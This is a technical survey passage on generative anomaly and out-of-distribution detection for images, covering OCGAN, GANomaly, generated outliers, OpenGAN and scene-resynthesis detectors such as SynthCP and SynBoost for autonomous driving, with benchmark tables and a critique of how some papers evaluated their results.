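Before each update of the autoencoder, the program draws random codes and moves each one five small steps to increase the classifier's confidence that the decoded image is not ordinary. It then trains the decoder to produce ordinary images from these codes too. Unlike AnoGAN's search for the best match to an image, this one looks for the codes that decode worst, and it runs only during training.

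OCGAN trains its autoencoder on a loss equal to ten times the squared reconstruction error plus the losses from both discriminators. Its anomaly score is the squared error alone, so it scores images the same way a plain autoencoder could.

On MNIST digits, the autoencoder alone had an average AUROC of 0.957. Adding the latent discriminator raised it to 0.959, the visual discriminator to 0.971 and the classifier to 0.975. The latent discriminator, the main idea of the adversarial autoencoder, therefore contributed almost nothing by itself. Perera and colleagues added the classifier because training can't sample every region when codes are long. The survey *One-Class Classification* (2021) makes a stronger claim than they do, describing every code as guaranteed to produce an ordinary image once training converges.

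Their comparison with other detectors also covers COIL100, which contains photographs of objects from many angles, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. Each test treats one class as ordinary, and novel images make up half of the test set. The table reports average AUROC. The adversarial autoencoder in the table is a 2018 detector by Pidhorskyi and colleagues that estimates how probable an image's code is.

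| Detector | MNIST | COIL100 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder without a discriminator | 0.899 | 0.949 | 0.908 |
| ALOCC, scoring D(x̂) | 0.880 | 0.809 | 0.753 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0.932 | 0.968 | 0.901 |
| OCGAN | 0.977 | 0.995 | 0.924 |

ALOCC did worse than the plain autoencoder on all three sets. OCGAN did best, but on clothing its lead over the plain autoencoder was only 0.016. In a separate MNIST comparison, a VAE without a discriminator scored 0.970 and OCGAN scored 0.975.

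OCGAN shows little clear advantage on more varied photographs. Its average on CIFAR-10 was 0.657, with 0.531 when cars were the ordinary class and 0.554 when trucks were. Perera and colleagues note that the objects in the other datasets are aligned and have no background, and that the method works best when an image shows a single concept; street scenes show many unaligned objects against a background.

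### GANomaly: comparing two codes

Pixel differences can be large for reasons that have nothing to do with an anomaly, such as a slightly shifted edge. Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2018) therefore compare codes in *GANomaly*, which they developed partly for finding weapons in X-ray images of baggage. An image x passes through the model as follows:

1. An encoder compresses x to a code z.
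2. A decoder rebuilds an image x̂ from z.
3. A second encoder, with the same layout as the first but its own weights, compresses x̂ to a code ẑ.

A discriminator also receives x and x̂ during training, and learns to classify x as real and x̂ as fake. The other three networks train together on the sum of three losses, averaged over the training images:

adversarial loss = Euclidean distance between the discriminator's features for x and x̂

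contextual loss = sum of |x − x̂| over all pixels

encoder loss = Euclidean distance between z and ẑ

The adversarial loss is a form of the feature matching that AnoGAN uses in its search. The contextual loss keeps each reconstruction close to its own input, since a realistic image of a different suitcase would not help detect anomalies. The encoder loss trains the model to give a normal image and its reconstruction the same latent code.

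Akcay and colleagues weighted the three losses 1, 50 and 1. Habib, Cho and colleagues (2023) started from weights of 1, 20 and 1 when they applied GANomaly to street scenes in *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes*. If the adversarial, contextual and encoder losses were 0.3, 0.05 and 0.2, the total with those weights would be

1 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.5

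The contextual loss makes up two thirds of this total. With a weight of 50, the total would be 3.0 and the contextual loss would make up five sixths of it. At both weights, training mainly rewards accurate reconstruction.

The anomaly score does not use the pixels or the discriminator:

A(x) = sum of |z − ẑ| over all numbers in the code

For example, an ordinary image with z = (0.8, −0.3, 0.5) and ẑ = (0.7, −0.3, 0.6) scores 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. An image of a bag with a gun in it might have z = (0.8, −0.3, 1.4), where the third number reflects the gun. If the decoder leaves the gun out, ẑ might be (0.7, −0.2, 0.5), and the score is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.1.

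### The assumption behind the score

Detection in this example depends on the gun being lost at the decoder. Akcay and colleagues assume that the first encoder captures the unusual content in z, but that the decoder can't reproduce it because it was trained only on ordinary images. The content is then missing from x̂, so the second encoder can't encode it.

The score may stay low if the decoder reproduces the gun, because both codes can then reflect it. The score may also stay low if the first encoder fails to encode the gun, because the model then rebuilds an ordinary bag and both codes describe that bag. A pixel comparison would catch the missing gun in the second case. Comparing codes makes the detector less sensitive to harmless pixel differences, but it adds a way to miss an anomaly.

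When Akcay and colleagues left the digit 2 out of training, the model still rebuilt 2s well, contrary to their assumption. They attribute this to the simplicity of MNIST and argue that the distance between the two encoders' codes still separated the 2s from the other digits. Training may explain this separation, since it makes the encoders agree on ordinary images only. On a well-rebuilt 2, they may disagree just because they have different weights. If so, the detector works on 2s for a different reason from the one its design relies on.

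The baggage results were mixed. On full X-ray images with concealed firearms, GANomaly had an AUROC of 0.882, compared with 0.712 for EGBAD and 0.703 for AnoGAN. On a second set of small X-ray patches, its AUROC was 0.747 for guns, 0.662 for gun parts and 0.520 for knives, which is close to guessing. The paper's table lists the overall patch result as 0.643, the average of those three figures, but its text lists it as 0.666. GANomaly was also faster than EGBAD on MNIST, taking 2.8 milliseconds instead of 8.9.

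These results may be somewhat optimistic. Akcay and colleagues chose the loss weights by comparing AUROC when the digit 2 was the anomaly, and reported that the same settings worked best on the other datasets. A user with no examples of anomalies could not tune the weights that way.

### What skip connections change

GANomaly's decoder rebuilds the image from the code alone, so the rebuilt image lacks detail that the code omits. The same group's *Skip-GANomaly* (Akçay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon, 2019) adds skip connections, which pass the output of an encoder layer directly to a matching decoder layer, so detail can reach the decoder without going through the code. A later paper on baggage screening, *Tensor Pooling Driven Instance Segmentation Framework for Baggage Threat Recognition* (2021), says this design produces better codes for detecting threats and needs less computation than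 GANomaly. *Detecting Anomalies using Generative Adversarial Networks on Images* (2022) adds a denser set of skip connections to GANomaly, also to preserve local detail in the rebuilt image.

The same skip connections can make a detector miss anomalies. *Divide-and-Assemble* (2021) warns that a network with these connections may learn simply to copy its input. If the copy is perfect, every image has a reconstruction error of zero, whether or not the bag in it contains a knife, and the AUROC of that error is 0.5. To prevent this, the paper's design places a learned memory module on every connection between encoder and decoder.

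In *Improved anomaly detection by training an autoencoder with skip connections*, Collin and De Vleeschouwer (2020) instead change the training task. They add artificial stains to pictures of flawless industrial products and train the network to produce the clean originals. A network that copies its input also copies the stain, so its training loss is high. They report that a network trained this way tends to return clean images even when real defects look different from the stains.

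Corrupting the training images may not be enough to prevent copying. *Self-Supervised Training with Autoencoders for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2022) reports that skip connections sometimes seem to make a network underuse the layers that repair corrupted regions. The paper adds a small module that compares the copied features with the decoder's own and outputs a weighted average of the two. The weights vary across the image, so the module can use copied detail in one place and the decoder's version in another. All these papers study networks other than Skip-GANomaly, so they give a reason to check whether it copies but don't measure how much it does.

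### GANomaly on Berkeley street scenes

In their driving test, Habib and colleagues applied GANomaly's assumption to the kind of images a car's monitor would receive. They used a package of 10,000 images from Berkeley DeepDrive, with labels for 19 classes. Berkeley DeepDrive covers city streets, highways and tunnels at different times of day and in weather from clear to snowy.

Four of those classes served as the novel objects: rider, train, motorcycle and bicycle. An image counted as novel if its labels included any of the four, and as ordinary otherwise. GANomaly trained on 6,239 ordinary images. The test set had 902 ordinary images and 957 novel ones.

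Habib and colleagues first ran their version of GANomaly on MNIST and came close to the published results, so an obvious coding error is unlikely to explain their later results on street scenes. They modified the architecture to reconstruct these scenes in high quality, and it worked as intended. In one example, the model reconstructed a motorcycle in the corner of the image without distortion, although no training image had a motorcycle among its labels and the decoder was supposed to be unable to reconstruct unfamiliar objects this well.

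They tried two anomaly scores. One was the original distance between z and ẑ. The other used the first encoder for both x and x̂, in the hope that slight distortions in the rebuilt objects would be easier to detect. This removes any difference between the codes that comes only from using two encoders. But if x̂ is almost identical to x, the two codes are almost identical too, whether or not the scene contains a motorcycle.

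Both scores failed at the chosen threshold of 0.5:

| | Original score | Variant with one encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images accepted | 886 | 460 |
| Ordinary images flagged | 16 | 442 |
| Novel images missed | 954 | 448 |
| Novel images flagged | 3 | 509 |
| True positive rate | 0.3% | 53% |
| False positive rate | 1.8% | 49% |

The paper's captions swap these results between the two scores. Its running text, a heading inside one of the tables, and its summary all support the assignment above. The summary describes the method as classifying almost all the novel images as ordinary. The mix-up does not affect the conclusion, since neither score is usable.

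With the original score, the detector flagged ordinary images more often than novel ones. With the variant, it flagged about half of each group, and the difference of four percentage points could be chance. Habib and colleagues had used 98 of the novel test images to choose the threshold, which should have made the results look better than they would on new data. They report no AUROC for the street scenes, so the original score may rank images slightly better than its result at this one threshold suggests.

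Some of the paper's other figures make the detector seem better than it was. The paper treats ordinary images as the positive class, so sensitivity is the share of ordinary images that the detector accepted. With the original score, it accepted 886 of 902, for a sensitivity of 0.98, and the paper lists an F1 of 0.64. A detector that never raised an alarm would have a sensitivity of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.65.

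The test was harder than it needed to be because it included images on which many detectors would fail. Habib and colleagues show an image labelled "train" in which no train is visible, others in which the novel object is tiny or barely visible, and one in which a train looks much like a building. GANomaly also compresses the whole scene into one code, so a small object has little influence on the score. A motorcycle that fills 60 by 40 pixels of a 1,280-by-720 image takes up about 0.3% of the area.

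Poor labels can't explain why the model rebuilt the clearly visible motorcycle. Habib and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the model's ability to rebuild novel objects and to those objects' similarity to familiar ones. Their changes to the architecture may have contributed, because the changes were meant to produce high-quality reconstructions, which helps with ordinary images but may also preserve anomalies. The paper doesn't compare the modified network with a weaker one, so its results can't show how much the changes mattered. A later section covers why autoencoders generally rebuild unusual content.

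### Why 96.3% accuracy was not a detection result

Habib and colleagues then reported an accuracy of 96.3% on the same test images, which they obtained by changing how they rescaled the scores. The detector now appeared to flag 913 of the 957 novel images and only 24 of the 902 ordinary ones.

GANomaly's usual rescaling maps all the test scores to the range from 0 to 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

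Applying this formula to all images together does not change their order, so AUROC stays the same. Habib and colleagues instead applied it separately to the ordinary and novel images, using each group's own lowest and highest scores. They then tried several thresholds and kept 0.47, which separated the two groups best.

For example, three ordinary images might score 10, 12 and 20, and three novel images 4, 12 and 14. Rescaling all six scores together uses a range of 4 to 20. Rescaling the two groups separately uses a range of 10 to 20 for the ordinary images and 4 to 14 for the novel ones.

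| Image | Raw score | Rescaled together | Rescaled separately | Separate result at 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A | 10 | 0.375 | 0.0 | Accepted, correct |
| Ordinary B | 12 | 0.500 | 0.2 | Accepted, correct |
| Ordinary C | 20 | 1.000 | 1.0 | Flagged, wrong |
| Novel D | 4 | 0.000 | 0.0 | Accepted, wrong |
| Novel E | 12 | 0.500 | 0.8 | Flagged, correct |
| Novel F | 14 | 0.625 | 1.0 | Flagged, correct |

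No threshold on the raw scores classifies more than three of the six images correctly, which is no better than flagging all of them. Rescaling the scores of ordinary and novel images separately raises the maximum to four, but this requires looking up the correct labels. The detector gave images B and E the same score of 12, but after rescaling, B's score becomes 0.2 because B is ordinary and E's becomes 0.8 because E is novel.

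The effect can be far stronger with larger groups. Suppose the test also included 900 more ordinary images and 900 more novel ones, all with a raw score of 12. The detector can't distinguish between these 1,800 images, but rescaling the two groups separately would classify all of them correctly and raise accuracy to 1,804 out of 1,806, or 99.9%. An accuracy of 96.3% obtained this way is therefore no evidence that GANomaly can distinguish ordinary scenes from novel ones.

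A car could not do this calculation, because choosing the range for a new image requires already knowing whether the image is novel, which is what the monitor is supposed to determine. Habib and colleagues call the accuracy excellent, but acknowledge that it depended on using the unknown images and conclude that GANomaly failed to detect the unknown scenes. A monitor could instead fix one range in advance from its training images and use it for every new image, but this would not change the order of the scores, so the AUROC would stay the same.

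## Using the discriminator, or generated outliers, as the detector

GANomaly needs its discriminator only during training, because its anomaly score compares codes. A simpler method is to keep only the discriminator and treat a low output as a sign of an abnormal image. Schlegl and colleagues tried this on retinal patches and got an AUROC of only 0.72. The mathematics of the discriminator shows that training the GAN better would not have solved the problem.

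### What the discriminator measures

To derive the formula for the best discriminator, Goodfellow and colleagues write the two averages in the training quantity V as a single integral, with p_data as the density of real images and p_g as that of generated ones:

V = ∫ [p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))] dx

An ideal discriminator can take any value at each image, so the best one maximizes the bracket separately for every x. Write a for p_data(x), b for p_g(x) and y for D(x). The bracket becomes a log y + b log(1 − y), and its slope with respect to y is a/y − b/(1 − y). The slope is zero when a(1 − y) = by, which gives y = a/(a + b), or

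D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If retinas with a certain layer shape are three times as common in the training set as among the generator's images, D* is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 for them. With a perfect generator, the real density a equals the generated density b, so D* is 1/2 for every ordinary image, common or rare. The discriminator therefore measures which of the two sources an image more likely came from, not how normal the image is. An image with a real density of 10⁻⁹ and a generated density of 10⁻¹² gets a D* of 0.999, although it hardly ever occurs.

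In a monitor, a useful value from D matters most for images that neither source produces, such as a street with a sleigh on it. For such images a and b are both zero, so the bracket is zero whatever D returns, and training never corrects D on them. A real network still returns a number for the sleigh image, but that number depends on how weights fitted to other images happen to extend to this one, and it could as easily be 0.9 as 0.1.

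The discriminator would be more useful as a detector if the generated images lay around the edges of the normal data instead of imitating it. Several researchers have therefore changed the generator to produce such outliers, and trained a classifier to assign them low confidence or reject them.

### Generating images near the edge of the ordinary data

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, build the detector into the classifier that needs monitoring. They add a penalty to its usual training loss:

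classifier loss = average of −log P(correct class) over ordinary images + β × average of KL(U ‖ P) over outliers

Outliers here are examples from outside the ordinary data, P is the classifier's set of class probabilities, and U gives every class the same probability. The KL term is zero when P equals U. With three classes, an outlier that gets probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% adds 0.93 to the penalty, while one that gets 40%, 30% and 30% adds about 0.01. After training, the detector flags any image whose largest class probability is below a threshold.

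This requires outliers to train on, but the space of possible outliers is too large to sample. Lee and colleagues illustrated their solution with two clusters of points in a square 100 units wide. When they drew 100 outliers from the whole square, the classifier stayed overconfident just outside the clusters. When they drew 100 from a smaller square, 40 units wide, the classifier was confident only on the clusters. They concluded that outliers close to the ordinary data are the most useful, and that training the classifier to be unsure about them might also make it unsure about points farther away.

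To make such outliers, they train a GAN whose generator lowers

generator loss = average of log(1 − D(G(z))) + β × average of KL(U ‖ P) over generated images

The first term is small when the discriminator mistakes a fake for a real image. The second is small when the classifier has low confidence in its predicted class. For a clear 7, the first term is small and the second is large, while random noise may give the opposite result. A malformed digit somewhere between a 4 and a 9 can keep both terms fairly small. Each round of training updates the discriminator, then the generator, then the classifier, which learns to make low-confidence predictions on the latest fakes.

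Lee and colleagues tested this on classifiers for SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). The table gives the share of outliers flagged at the threshold that falsely flags 5% of ordinary images. TinyImageNet contains photographs of 200 kinds of object, and LSUN contains photographs of scenes. The classifier in the last column trained on real outliers, which came from CIFAR-10 in the first three rows and SVHN in the others.

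| Ordinary images | Test outliers | Usual training | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 90.1% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7% | 25.4% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6% | 35.0% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% | 39.1% | 10.5% |

Generated outliers helped in every row, and classification accuracy hardly changed. But the CIFAR-10 classifier still missed 61% of the LSUN scenes. For the house-number classifier, real outliers worked better than generated ones, probably because varied photographs cover much of the range of images that aren't house numbers. House numbers are a poor sample of the images outside CIFAR-10, and using them as training outliers made the CIFAR-10 detector slightly worse on the other photographs.

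The results also depended on real outliers because Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each outlier dataset to choose β, the batch size and the learning rate. Like tuning GANomaly's loss weights, this requires examples of the anomalies.

### How much of the edge the fakes cover

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, dispute the idea that a classifier that is uncertain at the edge of the training data will also be uncertain farther out. These classifiers are piecewise linear, which means that far enough from the data, each class's raw score changes at a constant rate along any straight line. Suppose two classes start with equal scores, and one score rises by 2 per unit of distance while the other rises by 1. The gap between the scores equals the distance, so the classifier is 73% confident after one unit and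 over 99% confident after five.

This argument strictly holds only for inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range. Vernekar and colleagues therefore also ran a test in a bounded square, again with two clusters. A classifier trained to be unsure at the clusters' edges was highly confident about many points far outside them.

In a demonstration by Lee and colleagues, the fakes followed the whole edge of two clusters, but the classifier had already trained on outliers near the clusters. When Vernekar and colleagues trained everything together from the start, the fakes gathered along only part of the edge. Nothing in the generator's loss rewards covering the rest. Lee and colleagues had tried adding a term that pushes fakes apart. With it, their CIFAR-10 classifier flagged more LSUN scenes (49.1% instead of 39.1%) but fewer house numbers (13.2% instead of 25.4%).

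To catch the distant points, Vernekar and colleagues recommend adding a "reject" class for the outliers. In their two-dimensional test, this class correctly captured the points far from the clusters. Lee and colleagues had found that a reject class performed worse than their own loss. A reject class trained on house numbers caught none of the TinyImageNet or LSUN photographs at the 5% false-alarm threshold. The two findings are compatible, because a reject class can separate the ordinary data from everything else only if its training examples surround that data, and house numbers don't surround photographs.

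The same group later replaced the GAN with a variational autoencoder in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019). They make one kind of outlier by changing a training image in directions that the decoder can't produce, and another by decoding codes at the outer edge of the region where ordinary images are encoded. The first kind is as varied as the training images, because it starts from randomly chosen ones. With digits as the ordinary data and handwritten letters as outliers, AUROC was 0.996, compared with 0.930 for the method of Lee and colleagues. Small digits are an easy case, though, since the autoencoder encoded each one in only eight numbers.

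*Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (Sricharan and Srivastava, 2018) instead trains a generator to produce images on which the classifier is likely to be overconfident. When trained on handwritten characters, this generator produced well-defined fragments of characters, whereas a generator of the earlier type produced complete ones.

Two later designs look for the edge without a classifier. In *Tail of Distribution GAN (TailGAN)*, Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021) generate samples from the rare outer part of the data and describe the results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and baggage X-rays as competitive. In *OMASGAN* (Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris, 2021), they first train an ordinary GAN, then a second generator. The second generator's images should differ in distribution from the first's, but each should lie close to one of the first's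 images. They should also be spread out, which addresses the gaps directly. Finally, they train a new discriminator to separate these edge images from ordinary ones.

Dionelis and colleagues report that OMASGAN's average AUROC was higher than that of the methods it was compared with by at least 0.24 on MNIST and 0.07 on CIFAR-10. They describe the edge images as evenly distributed, but their argument for this assumes that training reaches a suitable minimum. They don't show that a finite set of generated images covers the edge of data as varied as street scenes.

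### Road users

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (2020), Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues applied Lee and colleagues' training method to objects cropped from driving images. They trained one classifier on four classes from the KITTI dataset, including cars and pedestrians, and another on ten classes from nuScenes. They used the generator only during training, so it adds no computation in the car.

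They also changed the score. For each class, they average the classifier's raw scores over the training images, giving a list μ. A new object with raw scores x then gets the cosine similarity between x and the μ of its predicted class:

cosine similarity = (x · μ) / (|x| |μ|)

A low similarity indicates an outlier. Suppose the average car has raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for car, truck and cyclist, and a deer gets 7, 4 and 3. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so it gives both a 94% probability of being a car. The deer's scores have a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the average car's, whereas identical scores would have a similarity of 1.

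The outliers were ImageNet photographs. The table gives AUPR twice for each dataset because its value depends on whether the outliers or the inliers are treated as the positive class.

| Training | Score | KITTI, finding ordinary objects | KITTI, finding outliers | nuScenes, finding ordinary objects | nuScenes, finding outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Largest probability | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
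| Usual | Cosine similarity | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Generated outliers | Largest probability | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Generated outliers | Cosine similarity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Training on generated outliers improved the results in all eight comparisons. On nuScenes, the gain in finding ordinary objects was only 0.03, because the cosine score reached 0.89 without a GAN. Nitsch and colleagues treat finding ordinary objects as the main measure and recommend the cosine score. Finding outliers is closer to what a safety monitor does, and the classifier's largest probability did this better than the cosine score once the classifier had trained on generated outliers. Nitsch and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because some ImageNet images contain cars and other familiar objects.

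Testing with ImageNet also doesn't match how the detector would be used on the road. ImageNet photographs can differ from cut-outs of driving images in camera, framing and background, and a detector can flag them because of those differences without recognizing that an object is new. Nitsch and colleagues do show a Viennese horse-drawn carriage that the probability score accepted as a car and the cosine score flagged. But it is one of three such examples, and the threshold was the one that gave the best results when the outliers were already known.

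### OpenGAN and the value of real outliers

Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, return to using the discriminator itself as the detector. They train it on ordinary data, generated outliers and, where available, real outliers. The discriminator raises, and the generator lowers,

V = average of log D(x) over ordinary data + λₒ × average of log(1 − D(x)) over real outliers + λ_G × average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random codes z

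Here x is usually a list of features from inside the vision system, such as the 720 numbers that a segmentation network computes for each pixel. The generator produces these lists too, which is easier than producing realistic images.

With λₒ = 0 this is an ordinary GAN, so its discriminator should end up useless, according to the derivation above. Kong and Ramanan found that the best discriminators came from partway through training. They save many versions and keep the one that best separates ordinary data from a small validation set of real outliers. Generated outliers can't replace that set, because a version's success at detecting them did not correlate with its success on real outliers, so the method needs some real outliers for selection even when it trains on none.

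Their test on street scenes used Cityscapes pixels outside the 19 standard classes, including strollers and the backs of traffic signs. They used 10 images for validation and 500 for testing.

| Detector | Real outliers in training | Generated outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | No | No | 0.721 |
| GAN discriminator on image patches | No | Yes | 0.549 |
| GAN discriminator on features | No | Yes | 0.709 |
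| Classifier on features | Yes | No | 0.861 |
| OpenGAN on features | Yes | Yes | 0.885 |

A detector trained only on generated outliers did slightly worse than the class probabilities that the segmentation network already produces. Most of the improvement came from real outliers, and adding generated ones raised AUROC by another 0.024. Few real outliers were needed. OpenGAN reached an AUROC of 0.761 with 10 training images containing marked outliers and 0.849 with 50.

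The comparison favours real outliers, because those in training and testing came from the same dataset. Kong and Ramanan also tested outliers from different datasets, using TinyImageNet as the ordinary data and each of four other datasets in turn as the training and test outliers. A classifier trained on the pixels of real CIFAR-10 outliers had an AUROC of 0.999 on other CIFAR-10 images but 0.101 on handwritten digits, which it mostly ranked as more ordinary than the ordinary images. Averaged over all 16 combinations, classifiers trained on features instead of pixels scored 0.918 with real outliers alone. The discriminator scored 0.984 with generated outliers alone, and adding real outliers did not change its score.

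Generated outliers therefore seem most useful when the available real ones are unlike those the system will meet, but the outliers in these tests were whole images from different datasets, which are much easier to detect than a stroller in a street. The choice of discriminator also remains a weak point. Kong and Ramanan warn that an unnoticed bias in the validation set could severely harm detection in use. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) calibrates a detector with ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong, which could substitute for outliers when they are scarce. Even a well-chosen OpenGAN discriminator needs calibration, because its output is not a reliable probability and a threshold of 0.5 may separate ordinary images from outliers badly despite a high AUROC.

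## Regenerating a street scene from its predicted labels

In Habib and colleagues' test, GANomaly rebuilt a motorcycle that it should have left out, because the decoder received a code computed from the whole image. Another family of detectors, designed for driving, gives the generator only the labels that the segmentation network assigned, one of 19 classes per pixel. The generator then creates a new street image from them. None of the 19 classes is "box", so the labels can't describe a box on the road.

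Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) developed this approach in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* after finding that autoencoders tend to produce a lower-quality copy of a street scene, whatever it contains.

### A lost box, step by step

Suppose a cardboard box has fallen off a truck and lies in an empty lane, near a parked blue car.

1. The segmentation network labels every pixel. It labels the box "road", like the asphalt around it, and the car "car".
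2. The generator paints a picture from these labels. It paints bare asphalt in place of the box. It also paints a car in the right place, but a white one, because the labels contain no colours.
3. A comparison network receives the photograph, the painted picture and the labels, and computes an anomaly score for each pixel. The box might score 0.9 and the car 0.1.
4. The monitor flags pixels above its operating threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags the box.

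Subtracting one picture from the other could not replace step 3. If the box has a brightness of 0.5 and the painted asphalt 0.4, they differ by only 0.1, while the blue car at 0.2 and the white one at 0.9 differ by 0.7. Subtraction would then flag the car and miss the box.

The generator belongs to a conditional GAN, which trains on photographs x paired with correct label maps y. The training quantity is

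V = average of log D(y, x) over real pairs + average of log(1 − D(y, G(y))) over label maps

Training works as in an ordinary GAN, except that the discriminator also receives the label map, so it can reject a realistic street image if a car is in the wrong place.

### Training the comparison on swapped labels

The comparison network has to flag a missing box but ignore a change of colour. Lis and colleagues train it to do this without showing it any anomalies. They start from Cityscapes photographs with correct labels and assign the wrong class to randomly chosen objects. The generator then produces an image from the altered label map, so a car relabelled as vegetation turns into foliage. The comparison network learns to mark only the relabelled objects. It learns to ignore colour from correctly labelled cars that the generator renders in a new colour.

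The network extracts features from both pictures with VGG, an existing image-recognition network, and correlates the two sets of features position by position at several scales. A smaller network processes the labels. A decoder then turns the results of both steps into a map of scores.

Lis and colleagues tested the method on LostAndFound, which shows small items such as cargo and toys on German streets, and on 60 web photographs of animals, rocks and other objects on or near roads. They trained the segmentation networks on Berkeley DeepDrive and the other two networks on Cityscapes. The method outperformed uncertainty estimates and an older autoencoder for road texture. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021) reports that its AUROC was 0.82 on LostAndFound and 0.83 on the web photographs. The LostAndFound figure rose to 0.93 when only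 the road surface counted, which excluded false alarms from buildings and pavements.

The comparison network did worse when either the regenerated image or the predicted labels were removed from its input, but it remained competitive. Some of the detection therefore doesn't depend on the regenerated image. Lis and colleagues don't report a running time.

### SynthCP: comparing features without a trained network

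SynthCP, the detector that Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Synthesize then Compare*, uses a simpler comparison for finding anomalous objects. It passes the photograph x and the painted picture x̂ through the segmentation network and compares the last layer's outputs f at each pixel:

score = 1 − cosine similarity of f(x) and f(x̂)

This avoids training a comparison network, but the outputs come from the same network that mistook the box for road. If that network computes (4, 1, 0) for the box and (5, 0, 0) for painted asphalt, the cosine similarity is 0.97 and the score is only 0.03.

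Xia and colleagues found that flaws in the regenerated image caused false alarms on ordinary objects. So where the segmentation network gives a pixel's chosen class a probability above 99.9%, they set the pixel's score to one minus that probability. This helps, but it replaces the comparison between the original and regenerated images wherever the network is most confident. A box labelled "road" with 99.95% probability scores 0.0005 however different the two images look. The rule can therefore miss confident mistakes, which are the main reason for regenerating the scene.

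SynthCP was tested on StreetHazards, which has 5,125 training images and 1,500 test images with 250 types of anomalous object. FPR95 in the table is the false positive rate at the threshold that detects 95% of anomalous pixels.

| Detector | AUPRC | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.022 | 0.661 | 91.7% |
| Largest class probability | 0.066 | 0.877 | 33.7% |
| SynthCP without the rule | 0.081 | 0.819 | 46.0% |
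| SynthCP | 0.093 | 0.885 | 28.4% |

SynthCP improved only slightly on the largest class probability, which requires no extra computation. SynthCP's AUPRC of 0.093 means that false alarms far outnumber correct ones at most useful thresholds.

A second version of SynthCP predicts which pixels the segmentation network has labelled wrongly, whether or not they show anything unusual. This version does have a trained comparison network. To get realistic errors for training it, Xia and colleagues repeatedly trained the segmentation network on three quarters of the 2,975 Cityscapes training images and collected its mistakes on the remaining quarter. Training the comparison network took about six hours on one graphics card, but they don't report how long it takes to check an image.

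On 500 other Cityscapes images, SynthCP detected the mistakes of an older segmentation network, FCN-8, with an AUPRC of 0.555. A network that received the photograph and labels but no regenerated image scored 0.522, and the largest class probability scored 0.503. With a newer segmentation network, the three scores were 0.500, 0.488 and 0.485. Regenerating the scene therefore added about 0.03 for FCN-8 and 0.01 for the newer network.

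The same idea gave mixed results on scans of pancreatic tumours. On 81 test cases, SynthCP's predicted Dice scores correlated at 0.61 with the actual ones, compared with 0.63 for a method based on tumour shape. Averaging the two raised the correlation to 0.68, so the methods seem to make different mistakes.

### SynBoost: adding the segmentation network's doubts

Di Biase and colleagues identify three ways a segmentation network can mislabel an anomaly. It may give the whole object one wrong class, as when a bird becomes a person. It may merge the object with its background, as happened to the box in the example. Or it may break the object into fragments, so that a dog becomes part person, part vegetation and part terrain.

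Repainting works poorly on fragments, because the generator can't make a sensible picture from them and the comparison becomes confused. But fragments usually mean that the segmentation network was unsure, and its class probabilities reveal this. Di Biase and colleagues' detector, SynBoost, therefore adds two maps of uncertainty. With p(c) as the probability of class c at a pixel, they are

entropy = −sum of p(c) log₂ p(c) over all classes

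softmax distance = 1 − largest p(c) + second-largest p(c)

Suppose a pixel on the box has predicted probabilities of 97% for road, 2% for sidewalk and 1% for vegetation. Its entropy is 0.22 and its softmax distance is 0.05, so neither map would reveal the box. A pixel on the dog with 40% for person, 35% for vegetation and 25% for terrain has an entropy of 1.56 and a softmax distance of 0.95. SynBoost computes a third map from the difference between VGG's features for the photograph and for the regenerated image.

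The comparison network receives all three maps along with the two pictures and the labels. SynBoost then averages the network's output with the same maps, using weights that Di Biase and colleagues chose by trying many combinations.

Di Biase and colleagues also changed the training data. Swapped labels imitate only objects that a network assigns to a single wrong class, and they come from hand-made label maps instead of a network's predictions. So they added objects from Cityscapes' "void" regions, which belong to none of the 19 classes, and trained the comparison network to mark them as anomalies. Their method therefore loses an advantage of the earlier one, which needed no outliers for training.

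The gain was large, as the following table shows. The results are averages over five training runs, measured on public validation images from Fishyscapes Lost & Found, a benchmark described below. Each row adds one component to the row above it.

| Version | AUPRC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| New comparison network, swapped labels only | 0.15 | 63% |
| With void objects in training | 0.39 | 64% |
| With uncertainty maps as inputs | 0.58 | 66% |
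| With the final averaging (SynBoost) | 0.55 | 40% |

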